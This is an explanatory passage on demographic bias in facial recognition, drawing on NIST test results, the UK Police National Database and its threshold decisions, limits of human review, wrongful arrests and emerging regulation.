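The exact ratio is unreliable. It compares the extremes among 50 narrow groups, so chance probably exaggerates it, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Differences between countries in the cameras and lighting used for official photographs may also affect it. Some photographs may carry the wrong name, which would lead NIST to count a correct match as a false one. Such errors are unlikely to explain a rate of one in 50, because about 2% of the pairs would have to show the same woman under two identities. They could matter more for the men, whose rate is so low that a few mislabelled photographs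 would change it.

Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice. The fair comparison is with the 23-fold gap between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, since the 358-fold gap also reflects sex and age. That still leaves a large disagreement about the size of the difference, though its direction is much better established. Klare knows how customers use these systems, which NIST's tests don't cover. But his company has an interest in a low figure, and nobody else can check his because he gave it in a private conversation.

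False negatives vary less between groups than false positives do, and they have different causes. NIST attributes them largely to photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better equipment can fix these problems. False positives occur even in perfect photographs, when a system gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than to pairs from another. Having too few faces from the higher-scoring group in the training data can cause this.

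Engineers who want to reduce the disparity would therefore start with the training data. Some evidence supports this. In a 2011 study, algorithms from Western countries did better on white faces and those from East Asia did better on East Asian faces. But balancing the number of images from each group isn't enough. One data set had equal numbers of images from four racial groups, and later researchers found that its Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the picture. Some experiments have found less bias after training on less balanced data.

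General improvements in accuracy don't reliably close the gap either. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their system to NIST over several years. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced the ratios between groups' error rates for race, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other companies had mixed results. A ratio can stay the same while everyone benefits, as when error rates of 2% and 4% fall to 1% and 2%. For unlocking a phone, those lower rates may be all that matters. For a search with a blurred image, where errors are far more common, the same ratio could mean many more innocent suspects in one group than in another.

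### Deliberate deception

None of these error rates covers people who set out to fool a system. A false positive rate of one in a million describes pairs of strangers who aren't trying to look alike. Someone on a watch list may disguise their face to get a false negative, while someone using another person's passport needs a false positive. Raising the threshold to stop impersonators makes it easier for people in disguise to avoid a match.

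NIST runs separate tests of the defences. FATE MORPH tests software that detects morphs, which are photographs that blend the faces of two or more people so that each may match the same document. FATE PAD tests software that detects presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera something meant to mislead it. Anyone who sees facial recognition mainly as a security system would naturally turn to detectors like these, along with staff who watch the cameras and a second proof of identity where the stakes are high.

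Protection against impersonation may also be unequal. At the threshold in NIST's test, the system would mistake about one in 50 West African women over 65 for a given other woman in the group, even without a disguise. For Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, the rate would be one in 15,000. A bank that used that system and threshold would protect the women's accounts much less well, so the disparity in false positives is partly a security problem.

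*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system's performance can degrade more for some groups than for others, as Nanda and colleagues had found for models that predict age. The researchers distorted photographs, for example by adding noise, and tested whether commercial and academic systems could still find the face. The systems generally made more errors on people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and on photographs in dim light. Women fare worse in NIST's data, so which sex is worse off depends on the task. The study has limited bearing on attackers, because its distortions were not chosen to defeat a particular system and because finding a face is only the step before recognising it.

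Defences against deception would not have helped the people whom police have wrongly arrested after ordinary facial recognition errors, because nobody was impersonating them. Stricter detection could also reject more honest travellers, and only testing by demographic group would show which groups were most affected.

### The UK Police National Database

All three concerns apply to the Police National Database, which British forces use to identify suspects from CCTV, phone footage and similar images. Police have been able to search it by face since 2013, and have used an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the database has about 19 million custody photographs, and forces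 run around 25,000 searches a month.

When the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned them in more than 99% of searches at the setting that police used. The problem was with people who weren't in the database, for whom any match is false. The news site DIGIT gives the false positive rates for white, Asian and Black people. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, gives the rate for Black women.

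The last two columns of the table show what share of matches would be wrong if 60% or 10% of the people police searched for were in the database. The 60% and 10% figures are invented. The calculation assumes that the system finds 99% of those who are in the database, whatever their group, and never returns a wrong person alongside the right one.

| People in the probe images | False positives per 1,000 searches for people not in the database | Matches that are wrong, if 60% are in the database | Matches that are wrong, if 10% are in the database |
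|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 (0.04%) | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Asian | 40 (4.0%) | 2.6% | 27% |
| Black | 55 (5.5%) | 3.6% | 33% |
| Black women | 99 (9.9%) | 6.3% | 47% |

An officer who sees a match for a white suspect can be fairly confident in it in either case. A match for a Black woman could be almost as likely to be wrong as right, and the officer would see no warning of this on the screen. The error rate for Black women is well above the average for Black people as a whole, so the rate for Black men must be well below that average. An auditor who checked race alone would have found a serious problem but underestimated it for Black women.

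These rates come from one threshold setting, and the size of the disparity depends on the setting. The Home Office says that the algorithm, as police used it, was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey report, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that at certain settings false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell them which threshold police were using.

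The chiefs' council had already ordered a stricter threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. According to its own documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the change would cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. How much that matters depends on how many of the lost matches were right, and the council's documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, don't settle this. As a rough guess from the laboratory's rates, if no group's false positive rate was above 9.9%, false matches alone could account for at most about 10 points of the 42-percentage-point drop. Most of the searches that lost their matches would then have returned the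 right person among their possible matches. But police images are often worse than test images, so the true share of false matches could be much higher.

The stricter threshold was therefore not a clear case of levelling down. It spared some innocent people, disproportionately Black women, but probably also made the police miss many genuine leads, some of them in crimes against Black women. Someone who adds up benefits and harms could defend either decision, depending on how they weigh a missed suspect against an innocent person wrongly matched. Someone who gives priority to the group with the most false matches would have kept the stricter threshold, at least until a better algorithm was available. Pete Fussey, who reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept the bias.

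A better algorithm could avoid much of this trade-off. The Home Office says it has bought one that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. That is encouraging, but a real difference could still go undetected. If 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database produced no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, more than seven times the old algorithm's rate for white people.

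Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the laboratory's report became public only in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

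### Human checks

The Home Office relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review each possible match, and the police must find other evidence before acting. The Home Office also asked the inspectorate of constabulary to examine how forces use these searches.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the *Guardian*'s coverage. Some didn't make enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Users had also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

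CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the brief experiment with a stricter threshold, which suggests that police had not gone back to that threshold, although the two counts may not cover the same searches. The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches. This makes it less reassuring that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database by November 2025, because an officer can't trace an arrest to an unrecorded search. There is also no count of people whom police questioned after a false match. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that ICO audits found better compliance with data protection rules in live facial recognition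 than in these database searches.

Even careful checking would leave much of the disparity. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false matches for every group, Black women outside the database would still face about 10 false matches per 1,000 searches, compared with 0.04 for white people. The actual result might be worse, because the false matches that reach a reviewer are the faces that look most alike. The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people missed many of the errors made by automatic systems. People are also less accurate with faces of other races than with those of their own, and adding a less accurate human judgement to a good system can lower its accuracy.

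A commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists thinks a simple rule requiring additional confirmation would probably remove most of the discriminatory effect. This is plausible if the confirmation comes from a different kind of evidence, such as phone records or an alibi. A second look at the same two photographs is much weaker confirmation.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, mostly of Black people. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. Officers then steered the victim towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper, and he spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage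 wasn't pregnant. The errors can affect anyone. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

Nine cases are few compared with the successes. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. But nine is a minimum, because a person may never learn that a search led the police to them. The count is also little help in estimating the rate for Black people, since nobody knows how many searches involved them.

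Better accuracy, a smaller disparity and stronger defences against deception can improve the system's answers, but they don't affect whom the police or a company choose to scan. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom officers selected for face checks in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny. On those figures, they were about 4.2 times as likely as anyone else to be scanned. If false positives were also 1.5 times as common for minorities, as Klare's low estimate would suggest, their risk of a false match would be 6.3 times as high as anyone else's. Part of the difference in scanning may come from where officers work, because the people in a city centre can differ from the area's population.

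The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in neighbourhoods where most people weren't white. Its staff followed, expelled or searched customers after false alerts, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Equal error rates wouldn't have spread these harms evenly, since most of the cameras were in those neighbourhoods. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and criticised it for failing to test the system's accuracy, enforce image standards or teach staff that alerts could be wrong.

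Governments have begun to regulate how police use facial recognition. Maryland allows police searches only for certain serious crimes and requires the authorities to tell the defence about them, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. In Britain, the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A week later, the inspectorate complained that no comprehensive law covers police facial recognition.

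New York's police treat a match only as a lead, which is not enough to justify an arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams, because the victim picked him out of a photo line-up after the software had suggested him. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. The software had selected him for his resemblance to the suspect, so a witness was likely to make the same mistake, and her identification was not separate evidence. Detroit now requires police to find other evidence before they put someone identified by a face search in a line-up.
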